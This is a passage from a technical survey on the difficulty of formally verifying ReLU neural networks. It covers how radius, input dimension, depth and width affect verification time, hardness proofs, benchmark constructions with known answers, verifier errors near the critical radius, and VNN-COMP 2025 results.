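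*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that verifying the same network, whose neurons output only two values, took longer as the radius grew. At a given radius, verification was faster for networks trained to withstand larger perturbations, whose critical radii are probably further from that radius.

A cleaner separation of the factors that affect verification time requires networks built for the purpose. Troxell and colleagues construct one family in which they choose the number of ReLU pairs, the radius and a guaranteed margin independently, with margins from 0.00001 to 100. They also place some queries at up to 0.9999 of the exact critical radius.

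### Reusing work from other radii

A search for the critical radius runs many nearly identical queries, and most verifiers start from scratch on each one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis et al., 2026) describes a verifier that reuses part of the earlier work. When it closes a branch, it records the combination of phases as a conflict, meaning that no counterexample in the box has those phases. A smaller box around the same image contains no new inputs, so the conflict still holds there, but it may not hold in a larger box.

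On the small network at radius 0.23, the branch with z2 inactive has a margin of at least 0.04. A verifier that closes this branch before finding the counterexample in the other branch can skip the closed branch at radius 0.21. If an attack finds the counterexample first, the verifier never branches and has no conflicts to reuse at 0.21. Verifiers with strong attacks should therefore get fewer conflicts from violated queries, although they still get conflicts from robust and timed-out ones.

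Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the verifier Marabou and searched for the critical radii of 1,000 MNIST images to within 0.001. A logic solver checked each partial choice of phases against the stored conflicts. Average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the search determined 185 radii within the time limit, up from 160. It recorded an average of 107 conflicts per image but used them about eight times, either to close a branch or to deduce another phase. The other 815 images stayed unresolved, so repeated work explains only a small part of the difficulty.

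The 2026 study by Bosman and colleagues uses warm-starting, which also proceeds from smaller to larger radii. The solver, SYMPHONY, keeps the search tree of a solved query. The linear program at each node gives a bound that is an affine function of the constants in the constraints, and in their formulation a new radius changes only those constants. SYMPHONY can therefore evaluate the old bounds at the new radius and continue from the old tree, refining it where the bounds have become too weak.

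When both queries were robust, warm-starting from the smaller radius reduced the average time from 503–730 seconds to 16–83 seconds, depending on the network. Warm-starting from a robust query also settled 170 queries that had timed out. When both queries were violated, they were already fairly quick without warm-starting, averaging 142 seconds. Warm-starting raised that average to 731 seconds and was slower in 116 of 120 cases.

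The large savings may partly reflect a weak baseline, since SYMPHONY lacked the bounding techniques that current verifiers use to avoid much of the search. Warm-starting from a different image at the same radius also cut the average time by 82% to 96%, even though a new image changes far more of the program than a new radius. Bosman and colleagues leave tests with verifiers such as α,β-CROWN to future work.

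## Input dimension, depth and width

The input dimension is the number of coordinates in the input box, and the perturbation radius sets the box's width in each coordinate. A verifier can split a box with few inputs into smaller boxes until simple bounds are tight enough, but with hundreds of inputs it usually has to split neurons instead.

### Halving five ranges or 784

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. (The full system has seven, but two of them only select which of 45 networks to use.) Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. Some of the benchmark's properties allow any value for both angles, so the input regions are large and the first bounds are often loose.

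The half-width of a first-layer neuron's range is the sum, over all inputs, of the input's half-width times the absolute value of its weight. If all inputs contribute equally, halving one of five input ranges narrows the neuron's range by 10%, but halving one of 784 narrows it by only 0.06%. To halve the neuron's range, the verifier has to halve every input range, which produces 2^d boxes for d inputs, or 2^(k·d) after halving each input range k times.

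| Inputs | One halving each | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10^236 | about 10^472 | about 10^708 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10^925 | about 10^1850 | about 10^2774 |

α,β-CROWN needed 7.2 million subproblems for 138 ACAS Xu properties, an average of about 52,000 each, which is slightly more than halving every input three times would produce. Many of these queries still take only about two seconds because bounding such a small network takes little computation, while the same verifier leaves some CIFAR-10 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds.

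Input splitting that halves each of d inputs k times takes k·d decisions to get from the original query to a fully divided subproblem. Neuron splitting takes at most U, the number of unstable neurons. For ACAS Xu, halving each of the five inputs three times takes 15 decisions, while U can be as high as 300. For the five MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared, halving each input once would take 784 decisions, more than the average number of possibly unstable neurons in any of them. Most searches stop well before either limit.

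An input split narrows the range of every neuron that depends on that input, so it can stabilise many neurons at once, whereas a neuron split fixes the phase of one neuron and adds only a single inequality on the inputs. Input splitting can take less work than one would expect from the number of inputs, because a verifier needs to split only the coordinates that affect the margin.

### What theory says for a fixed number of inputs

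Checking a list of points can be enough to verify a shallow network exactly if it has very few inputs. Soltanalian did this in the noise experiments, on networks with three inputs and one layer of 32 ReLUs. The output is affine between the planes where ReLUs change phase, so its maximum over the input box occurs at a point where three planes meet, each either a ReLU boundary or one of the box's six faces. These 38 planes form 8,436 triples, and the program evaluated the network at every intersection inside the box.

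The same 32 ReLUs would give 850,668 combinations with five inputs and about 15.8 billion with ten. The second number is larger than the total number of possible phase combinations, which is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse an algorithm for networks with any number of layers. The algorithm first lists the regions of input space on which the first hidden layer is affine. With n neurons per layer and input dimension d, there are at most about n^d such regions. Within each region, the next layer's pre-activations are affine in the inputs, so that layer divides the region into at most about n^d smaller ones, giving at most about n^(h·d) regions after h hidden layers. The algorithm then solves one linear program per region for each inequality in the property. Its total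 time is n^(h·d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the query.

For one hidden layer this is about n^d, which is polynomial when d is fixed. For the six layers of an ACAS Xu network it is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far less than 2^300 but still too many regions to visit individually. A small input dimension therefore doesn't by itself explain why a verifier needs only two seconds. To finish that quickly, the verifier also has to settle very many regions with one bound.

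Froese and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in 2^o(v) time, where o(v) stands for anything that grows more slowly than v. Under this assumption, no algorithm can decide whether a network's output is ever positive in time

ρ(d) · N^o(d),

whatever the function ρ. The power of N therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs. This rules out an algorithm that takes 2^d·N^3 steps, but not one that takes N^(d/10). The result holds for every fixed number of hidden layers, including one, and even if all biases are zero.

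The theorem is about all possible inputs, but if the network has no biases, it also applies to any box around the origin, because scaling an input down does not change the sign of the output.

For one hidden layer, the proof encodes a graph problem. The nodes of a graph have k colours, and the question is whether one can pick one node of each colour so that every two of them share an edge. The network has one input per colour, and each node has a number w. Three ReLUs produce a spike at that number:

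ReLU(8·(x − w + 1/8)) − ReLU(16·(x − w)) + ReLU(8·(x − w − 1/8)).

This spike is 1 at x = w and 0 at any x more than 1/8 away from w. For every edge, three more ReLUs produce a similar spike where the sum of two inputs equals the sum of the numbers of the edge's two nodes. The node numbers come from a list such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, in which every pair has a different sum, so the sum identifies the edge.

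Each colour and each pair of colours can add at most 1 to the output. With three colours, the maximum output is 6 if the three nodes exist and at most 5 otherwise. A final constant shifts the output so that it can be positive only if the nodes exist. Removing the biases requires one more input. An algorithm whose running time depended only mildly on d would therefore find such groups of nodes faster than the hypothesis allows.

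Verification is NP-hard even with a single input if depth is unlimited. The proof encodes k choices as the digits of one number, which the network extracts using one hidden layer per digit. Having few inputs guarantees a polynomial-time algorithm only if the number of layers is also limited. Narrow layers do not remove the hardness.

### How depth loosens bounds

A small example shows how an error in one layer affects the next. Take two inputs between −1 and 1, two first-layer neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and a second-layer neuron with pre-activation

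z = h1 + h2 − 2.5.

Both first-layer pre-activations range from −2 to 2. Interval arithmetic allows h1 and h2 to both equal 2, although no input produces this. The triangle relaxation gives h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and h2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, so their sum is at most x1 + 2.

| | True value | Triangle bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest h1 + h2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest z | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
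| Largest ReLU(z) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Phase of the second-layer neuron | inactive | undetermined | undetermined |

The second-layer neuron is always inactive, but neither method can prove it. A third layer would then receive a possible value of 0.5 or 1.5 from a neuron that always outputs zero, and that layer's weights could enlarge the error. Every layer can add neurons that are wrongly treated as unstable in this way, and each adds its own relaxation error.

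Cutting the range of x1 at 0 and 0.5 tightens the bound enough to show that z is always negative: on the three resulting boxes, the triangle bounds limit z to at most −1.17, −0.7 and −0.1. Splitting on the phases of h1 and h2 instead also takes three cases to fix the neuron's phase. With only two inputs and two unstable neurons, neither kind of split has an advantage.

Xiao and colleagues measured much larger overcounts of unstable neurons in the third layer of MNIST classifiers than in the first two layers, which fits this pattern.

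### Width, convolution and weight scale

A wider layer has more neurons that can be unstable. Doubling the width doubles U if the share of unstable neurons stays the same, but that share may change with width, and it depends strongly on training.

Width can also loosen interval bounds. Suppose a neuron has n incoming weights, drawn at random with mean zero and variance 2/n, a common way to initialise ReLU networks. Their absolute values add up to about 1.13·√n, which is 8 for n = 50 and 80 for n = 5,000. Interval arithmetic multiplies the half-width of the incoming ranges by this sum, but the neuron's response to typical changes does not grow with n, because contributions of opposite sign mostly cancel. The interval therefore becomes looser as the previous layer gets wider, at least until training changes the weights.

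This calculation depends on how many values feed into one neuron. A fully connected neuron on an MNIST image has 784 incoming weights, while a convolutional neuron with a 5×5 filter has 25. Convolutional layers should therefore have tighter intervals, although a convolutional network often has far more neurons in total.

There is little evidence on how residual links, which carry values past one or more layers, affect verification difficulty. In experiments by Tjeng and colleagues, only 1.8% of the ReLUs in the residual CIFAR-10 network were possibly unstable, but the network's training and poor accuracy could explain that as well as its architecture could.

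The size of a network's weights is, on its own, a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the network's function nor the neuron's phase. The relaxation error grows tenfold at the neuron, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. A neuron is unstable when its input range is wide compared with the distance from the range's midpoint to zero. The L1 penalty of Xiao and colleagues probably helped by narrowing ranges relative to that distance.

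### Changing one factor at a time

Networks in published comparisons usually differ in several ways at once. To separate the factors, Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) changed one property of an MNIST query at a time in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*. The table lists the trials most relevant to size, and two on the radius and the trained weights. "Settled" means the verifier reached a definite answer.

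| Factor | Values | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in total, over four layers | 16, 64, 256 | Planet | time rose |
| Layers, with 256 neurons in total | 1, 2, 4 | Planet | time rose |
| Layer type, with equal numbers of neurons | fully connected or convolutional | ERAN | number settled changed |
| Input dimension | 1/16, 1/4 or all of the original | BaB | number settled rose |
| Perturbation radius | 0.01 to 0.1 | Reluplex | time rose |
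| Initial weights | ten training runs | Planet | number settled changed |

Contrary to expectation, BaB settled more queries when the images had more pixels. Xu and colleagues don't explain why. Some of the extra settled queries may have been violations, which also count as settled. If every pixel may change by the same amount, more pixels give an attacker more ways to change the network's answer. Larger images could also have led to different weights, because every change of architecture required new training.

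The effects also depended on the verifier. Input dimension affected BaB but not Reluplex, and the radius affected Reluplex but not another verifier, Neurify. The team looked for at least one case in which each factor mattered and did not try to rank the factors or measure how they interact. The trials show that size can affect verification when the radius and task stay the same, but the team did not report the number of unstable neurons, so it is unclear whether that number explains the effect.

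The same paper introduced GDVB, a program that generates benchmarks from one original network and property. Testing every combination of factors would take too long, so GDVB chooses a smaller set in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. With three factors that have two settings each, four networks are enough instead of eight. GDVB then trains each altered network to imitate the original, which keeps their accuracies similar.

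Xu and colleagues applied it to an MNIST classifier with 48,074 neurons and to DAVE-2, an 82,669-neuron network that computes a steering angle from a camera image. They ran nine verifiers for up to four hours per query. The two best solved a median of more than 20 of the 30 MNIST problems but fewer than half of the 44 DAVE-2 problems. Reluplex handled several fully connected layers but did poorly on convolutional layers and large networks, where Planet did better. All these verifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so their limits are of historical interest, but the results show that no ranking of architectures by difficulty held for every tool.

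Later papers used GDVB mainly to make hard benchmarks. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used it to create 60 difficult CIFAR-10 problems. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* combined 38 generated networks with 16 properties, ran two strong verifiers on all 608 combinations for up to 200 seconds each, and ended up with a 90-problem benchmark. Neither paper used the generated networks to estimate how much each factor affects difficulty.

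### Control networks with two to eight inputs

Networks for control have few inputs, so they allow a comparison at the low end of input dimension. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) verified neural control barrier functions in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*. These networks are similar to the barrier certificates described earlier, but they must also guarantee that at every state on the boundary of the safe set, some permitted control action keeps the system inside.

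Their program first divides the state space into a grid of small boxes and uses bounds to discard those that the boundary cannot cross. In each remaining box, it uses interval arithmetic to find the neurons that may be unstable. It lists the possible combinations of their phases, then solves linear programs to remove those that do not occur on the boundary. Finally, it checks safety in each remaining region and where regions meet.

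| Inputs | Hidden ReLUs | Regions on the boundary | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 65 | 4.9 s |
| 2 | 64 + 64 | 102 | 31.8 s |
| 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s |
| 2 | 512 + 512 | 1,150 | 620 s |
| 3 | 32 | 436 | 7.4 s |
| 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 185 s |
| 3 | 64 + 64 | 6,545 | 11,749 s |
| 6 | 8 + 8 + 8 | 270 | 89 s |
| 6 | 32 + 32 + 32 | 207,405 | 13,906 s |
| 8 | 16 | 37 | 35.1 s |

Verifying networks with two layers of 64 ReLUs took 32 seconds with two inputs and more than three hours with three, a factor of 370. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the dimension of the system "plays the most important role". But the two-input network was for a standard polynomial test problem and the three-input network was for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, so more than the dimension changed. The network with eight inputs and 16 ReLUs took 35 seconds, less than some networks with two or three inputs.

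The number of regions gives better evidence for an effect of dimension. In a d-dimensional state space, the boundary of the safe set has d−1 dimensions, so if it is reasonably smooth, a layer of n neurons should cut it into about n^(d−1) pieces. With two inputs, widening the layer from 32 to 1,024 neurons should multiply the number of regions by 32, and the measured factor was 27. With three inputs, widening it from 32 to 128 neurons should multiply the number by 16, and the measured factor was 13. An extra input therefore makes the number of regions grow faster with width, much as theory predicts.

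Some of the increase in time probably comes from the method, because a grid with a fixed number of cuts per axis grows exponentially with input dimension, whatever the network. For the eight-input network with 16 ReLUs, finding just 37 regions took nearly all the time. But the grid is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the method of Ren and colleagues, which needs no such grid, also took longest on a six-input network.

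Depth increased the running time far more than the number of regions. With three inputs and 128 ReLUs, a network with two layers had only 15% more regions than a network with one, but took 63 times as long. Almost all the extra time went into finding regions. Interval bounds are exact for the first layer in each grid box but not for the second, where each neuron wrongly classed as unstable can double the number of combinations to test. This would explain most of the slowdown, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds could slow the growth in combinations.

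### Size once unstable neurons are counted

The number of neurons has little effect by itself if most of them are stable, as Li and Nguyen's same-size controls showed on fully connected networks. Those controls also had an extra layer, so added depth need not make verification much harder. The new neurons mostly passed on existing values, so they added little or no error to the bounds. Layers that mix many uncertain values, as in the example with h1 and h2, are more likely to make verification harder.

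A larger network still takes more work per subproblem, even when its neurons are stable. The verifier passes bounds through every layer, and linear programs have more terms when layers are wide and dense. This extra work grows roughly with the number of weights, not exponentially.

Depth affects difficulty even when the number of truly unstable neurons stays the same, because bounds loosen with depth and the verifier then treats some stable neurons as unstable. A count of unstable neurons based on computed bounds includes these misclassified neurons, so it captures part of the effect of depth. It doesn't measure the size of the relaxation errors, which can differ greatly between two networks with equal counts.

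Input dimension also matters when the number of unstable neurons is fixed. With few inputs, most combinations of neuron phases in a wide layer cannot occur, and a verifier can split the inputs instead of the neurons. Measuring the size of this effect in practice would require changing the number of inputs while keeping the unstable neurons, their relaxation errors and the margin the same. None of the comparisons above did this, and retraining a network for a different input size changes all three.

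## Testing five difficulty measures on networks known to be robust

When a verifier times out on a trained network, the property may be true but hard to prove, or the network may have a counterexample that no attack has found. Benchmark designers often keep only such queries. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of image transformers whose designers removed every query for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or a fast bound proved the property.

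ReluSplitter, Li and Nguyen's rewriting program, preserves a query's answer, but someone still has to know the original answer. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) instead hid counterexamples in the queries of the SoundnessBench benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in the competition's version is violated, so a verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug. The benchmark tests whether verifiers are correct, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to prove a true property.

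Troxell and colleagues did the reverse with VeriStress-GT, a program that builds queries whose properties hold by construction. If a verifier times out on one of them, it has failed to find a proof that exists.

### Nine constructions and five verifiers

The study used 225 queries from nine constructions, each with settings such as width, depth, radius or guaranteed margin. Six of the constructions produce ReLU networks and account for 168 queries. The other three use attention layers or neurons that raise their input to a power. Five verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum, had up to 600 seconds per query. For comparison, the verifiers also ran on two existing benchmarks, MNIST_fc with 90 queries and oval21 with 30, with a limit of 360 seconds. All runs used a server with 32 processor cores. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT ran on machines with graphics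 processors, so their times in this study may be unusually long.

One construction computes the exact critical radius of a small network. For each wrong class, a mixed-integer program finds the size of the smallest perturbation that makes that class tie with the correct one. The critical radius is the smallest of these values. Computing it is as hard as verification, so the networks have only 50 inputs and two hidden layers of at most 100 ReLUs each. Most of the other constructions rely on a short algebraic argument that works for networks of any size.

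The 22 queries on polynomial networks have weaker guarantees. The program places the original input at a chosen distance from a known point on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. It then searches the box from 50 random starts for any other boundary point. The search can miss one, so a query that times out could still have a violation.

### The five measures and what they cost

Troxell and colleagues describe each query with five numbers, which they call its difficulty profile and compute without running a verifier. In the table, a gradient is the list of the margin's slopes with respect to each input coordinate, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

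| Measure | Definition | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin | lowest margin among N inputs sampled from the box | N runs of the network |
| Relative IBP gap | (smallest sampled margin − interval lower bound on the margin) / (size of the smallest sampled margin + η) | one interval pass, plus the same samples |
| Unstable fraction | ReLUs whose interval contains zero / all ReLUs | the same interval pass |
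| Local affine behaviours | logarithm of the number of different gradients among the samples, after scaling and rounding | N gradients |
| Effective gradient dimension | average over the samples of (sum of absolute slopes)² / (sum of squared slopes + η) | the same N gradients |

Computing a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the profile takes much less computation than the exact quantities it approximates. Finding the true smallest margin would itself answer the query, and counting the affine pieces exactly is #P-hard. Before counting gradients, the program divides them by the size of the largest gradient in the box, which must also be estimated, and rounds the results to a grid.

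If the smallest sampled margin is positive and we ignore the effect of η, a relative gap above 1 means the interval bound is negative, so intervals alone can't prove robustness. The effective gradient dimension is close to 1 if the margin responds to a single input coordinate and close to k if it responds equally to k of them.

The table below shows the profile of the three-neuron network from the earlier examples if the samples include the worst input and every affine piece. The last column repeats the earlier counts of pieces needed with intervals.

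| Radius | Smallest margin | Relative IBP gap | Unstable fraction | Different gradients | Effective dimension | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.219 | 0.005 | 88 | 2/3 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 |

The relative gap rises sharply in the last row mainly because the margin in its denominator is so small. It therefore reflects closeness to a violation as well as loose bounds.

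Sampling can change these numbers greatly. At radius 0.219, z3 is active in only 0.4% of the box, and 100 uniformly random samples would miss that part about 65% of the time. The smallest sampled margin would then be at least 0.062 instead of 0.005, the relative gap would be at most 8 instead of 88, and the program would find two gradients instead of three. Troxell and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing some of their samples near the edges of the box, where this network has its worst input. But any sample covers very little of a box with hundreds of dimensions. The count of affine behaviours also can't exceed the number of samples, even if the box contains 2^100 activation patterns.

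### Two neurons that are never both inactive

One construction uses pairs of ReLUs with opposite slopes. Each pair has pre-activations γ + t and γ − t, where γ is a positive number and t is a weighted sum of the changes to the input. The larger of the two ReLU outputs is γ + |t|, which is at least γ. The score of the correct class is the smallest of these larger outputs across all pairs, and every other score is zero, so the margin is at least γ for every input.

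Suppose γ is 0.1 and t ranges from −1 to 1 over the box. Both pre-activations then range from −0.9 to 1.1, so both neurons are unstable. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it allows both outputs to be zero, although no input produces this. The lower bound on the larger output is therefore 0, which is not enough to prove that the margin is positive.

A relaxation that tracks how both neurons depend on t can avoid this error. Each ReLU output is at least its pre-activation, so the larger output is at least the average of the two pre-activations, which is 0.1. But the network must also take the minimum over the pairs. For two pairs with values a and b, it computes this as

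a − ReLU(a − b).

If the pairs depend on different inputs, a and b each range from 0.1 to 1.1, and a − b ranges from −1 to 1. The top edge of the triangle gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ 0.5·(a − b) + 0.5, so the proved lower bound on the minimum of a and b is 0.5·(a + b) − 0.5. This bound can be as low as −0.4, while the true minimum is never below 0.1. Splitting on the sign of a − b removes the error because the minimum is then a in one case and b in the other. The largest networks in the study have 128 pairs, which require 127 such comparisons.

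PyRAT proved all 14 of these queries in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou proved two. The relative gap, the unstable fraction and the effective gradient dimension were all large on the harder queries. This construction is therefore a good test for branching methods, but it can't show which of the three causes a timeout.

### A simple function with loose bounds

Another construction makes bounds loose while keeping the function simple. The correct score is fixed at zero, and each wrong score is a sum of ReLUs with positive output weights, minus a constant. Such a sum is convex, so its maximum over a box is at a corner. The program finds this maximum by checking the corners and sets the constant slightly above it, which guarantees a positive margin.

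The neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) from the example on depth show how this works. On that example's input box, their sum is at most 2, but the triangle relaxation allows 3 and intervals allow 4. Let the margin be

2k + 0.1 − k·(h1 + h2),

where k controls how steep the function is. The smallest margin is 0.1 for every k.

| k | Smallest margin | Triangle bound | Interval bound | Relative IBP gap |
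|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.9 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | −999.9 | −1,999.9 | 20,000 |

Raising k does not change the unstable neurons or the affine pieces, but a query that could be proved immediately with interval bounds now requires splitting. In the study, the steepness setting ranged from 0.0001 to 1,000,000.

Troxell and colleagues found only one affine behaviour in the samples from these queries, and an effective gradient dimension close to zero. By definition, the dimension can be that low only if the gradient almost vanishes, so the margin was nearly flat wherever they sampled. Even so, verifiers slowed down or timed out as the relative gap grew. This supports the idea that loose bounds can make a query hard even when the function looks simple. The evidence is imperfect because the number of ReLUs in the sum also varied, from 16 to 4,096,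 and samples can miss places where the margin changes.

### What the verifiers proved

The table gives the number of correct answers and, in brackets, the average time in seconds. A run that timed out counts as the full time limit. The table leaves out five very easy queries and the three constructions without ordinary ReLU networks.

| Construction or benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
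|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs never both inactive | 14 | 13 (70) | 2 (508) | 6 (510) | 14 (21) | 0 |
| Exact critical radius | 31 | 19 (242) | 19 (229) | 27 (127) | 19 (99) | 24 (136) |
| Convex sums of ReLUs | 22 | 19 (170) | 12 (274) | 19 (161) | 19 (94) | 0 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 (177) | 34 (168) | 35 (236) | 36 (134) | 31 (204) |
| Contractive layers | 50 | 50 (61) | 50 (8) | 50 (232) | 50 (4) | 50 (2) |
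| MNIST_fc | 90 | 41 (225) | 38 (212) | 35 (267) | 47 (163) | 37 (209) |
| oval21 | 30 | 15 (237) | 20 (111) | 18 (161) | 8 (284) | 3 (329) |

Over all nine constructions, α,β-CROWN proved 193 of the 225 queries, NeuralSAT 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 102 (though the published nnenum counts for each construction add up to 105). These totals partly reflect which networks each program can read. For example, Marabou failed on all 57 queries with attention or polynomial layers, and nnenum either ended with an error or didn't support the network on 77 queries.

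All five verifiers proved every query on the contractive networks, which had up to ten blocks of layers. Each block multiplies the difference between two inputs by a factor below 1, so the effect of a perturbation shrinks with depth. The program's target was to make 10% to 70% of the neurons unstable. Interval widths probably also shrink from block to block, which would explain why a high unstable fraction and a small guaranteed margin did not make these queries hard.

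In the networks with paired biases, two neurons receive the same value s but have different biases, and the network subtracts the output of the neuron with the smaller bias from the output of the other. The difference is never negative. But if s ranges from −1 to 1 and the biases are 0.1 and −0.1, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.9, and the triangle relaxation still only raises it to about −0.4. No verifier proved more than 36 of these 46 queries. As with the pairs that are never both inactive, the main difficulty is that the bounds lose the connection between neurons that depend on the same input.

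### Which measures go with timeouts

Troxell and colleagues compared timeouts with solved queries using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value of a measure than a randomly chosen solved query. An AUC of 0.5 means the measure does not separate the two groups.

The unstable fraction had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective gradient dimension was small, plausibly because a verifier can then split the few inputs that matter. This is weaker evidence about the number of unstable neurons, because the fraction ignores network size. A network with 50 unstable neurons out of 100 has the same fraction as one with 5,000 out of 10,000, but the exponents in their worst-case bounds differ by a factor of 100. The fraction can also count stable neurons as unstable, because it relies on interval bounds.

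The existing benchmarks suggest two further sources of difficulty. The last 16 queries of MNIST_fc have relative gaps of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude larger than the others. Troxell and colleagues take this as a sign that loose bounds were the main obstacle. But verifiers such as α,β-CROWN don't rely on intervals alone, so the gap may also reflect other difficulties. In oval21, seven queries that were each proved by at most two verifiers have an effective gradient dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. Part of that difference comes from image size, since the dimension can't exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for an MNIST image.

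A separate test on polynomial networks changed one setting at a time. α,β-CROWN had 300 seconds for each query, and the known boundary point was always 0.02 from the original input.

| Radius as a share of the distance to the known boundary point | Queries | Proved | Mean time when proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5 | 5 | 7.9 s |
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 6.6 s |
| 99.5% | 5 | 1 | 7.9 s |

On these 15 queries, closeness to the boundary separates timeouts from proofs with an AUC of 0.9. The verifier found fewer proofs near the boundary, but those it found took about as long as proofs further away. Raising the number of inputs from 50 to 300, or the number of hidden neurons from 50 to 500, caused no timeouts. Raising the power the neurons compute from 16 to 22 made three in five queries time out. These results support the idea that distance to a violation matters, but they don't test the effect of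 unstable neurons because the networks have no ReLUs.

The AUC comparison combines very different kinds of networks, so a measure may score well by distinguishing one construction from another rather than easy from hard queries of the same kind. Troxell and colleagues also tried 22 other measures or variants, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the raw number of unstable neurons. They often dropped candidates that correlated weakly with running time or timeouts, so the remaining five may do less well on new networks. The computation required limited how many random seeds they could test, and they do not claim that the five measures fully predict running time.

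### Wrong answers just inside the critical radius

All 225 queries were built to be robust, but Marabou wrongly reported five violations, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these wrong answers mainly to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers gave wrong answers when the radius was 0.999 times the exact critical radius.

The small network shows how this can happen. Its critical radius is 0.22. At 0.999 times that radius, the smallest margin is 0.0011, and at 0.99999 times it is 0.000011. A program that accepts a counterexample whenever the margin is below 0.0001 would reject the worst input in the first case but accept it in the second, although the network is robust at both radii. A tolerance on the input has a similar effect. If each coordinate may lie 0.0003 outside the box, a program checking 0.999 times the critical radius effectively checks a radius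 of 0.22008, where a real counterexample exists.

The competition had the same problem. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues note, a proof and a counterexample for the same query could therefore both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers compute the network's output with a fixed version of a standard program. If that output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its answer to penalise another verifier that reported a proof.

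Known answers also revealed an error in the opposite direction. When Troxell and colleagues set the radius above the critical value, one verifier reported proofs of properties that were violated. Its preliminary check tested each incorrect class in turn but appeared to return only the last result, so a counterexample found for an earlier class could be missed. The developers have since fixed the bug.

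Verification algorithms usually assume exact arithmetic, but the organisers' reference program rounds its results. Even under the competition's new rule, these rounding errors can determine whether an input extremely close to the boundary counts as a counterexample.

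## Timeouts, running-time distributions and their prediction

In the main track of the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 queries, or 95%. All 124 unsolved queries came from four of the 16 benchmarks. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six benchmarks from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The traffic sign and vision transformer benchmarks were in a second track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for.

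| Benchmark | Limit per query | Queries | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 20 s | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0% |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 43 | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 100 s | 200 | 137 | 38 | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 s | 200 | 100 | 29 | 35.5% |
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 200 | 125 | 0 | 37.5% |

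safeNLP, the largest benchmark, supplied 40% of the queries in the main track, and without it the overall share of unsolved queries rises from 4.6% to 7.7%. "Unsolved" also includes crashes and "unknown" answers, which the published counts don't separate from timeouts.

A query with a wrong proof counts as solved until someone shows that the proof is wrong. On the 200 CIFAR-100 queries, the verifier NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so at least 19 queries received both answers. NNV has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding errors in counterexamples, NNV received 19 penalties.

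The time limits depend more on the number of queries than on their difficulty. The organisers cap the sum of all limits in a benchmark at six hours, which is almost exactly enough for 1,080 queries at 20 seconds each, 186 at 116 seconds or 45 at 480 seconds.

### Quick answers, timeouts and few in between

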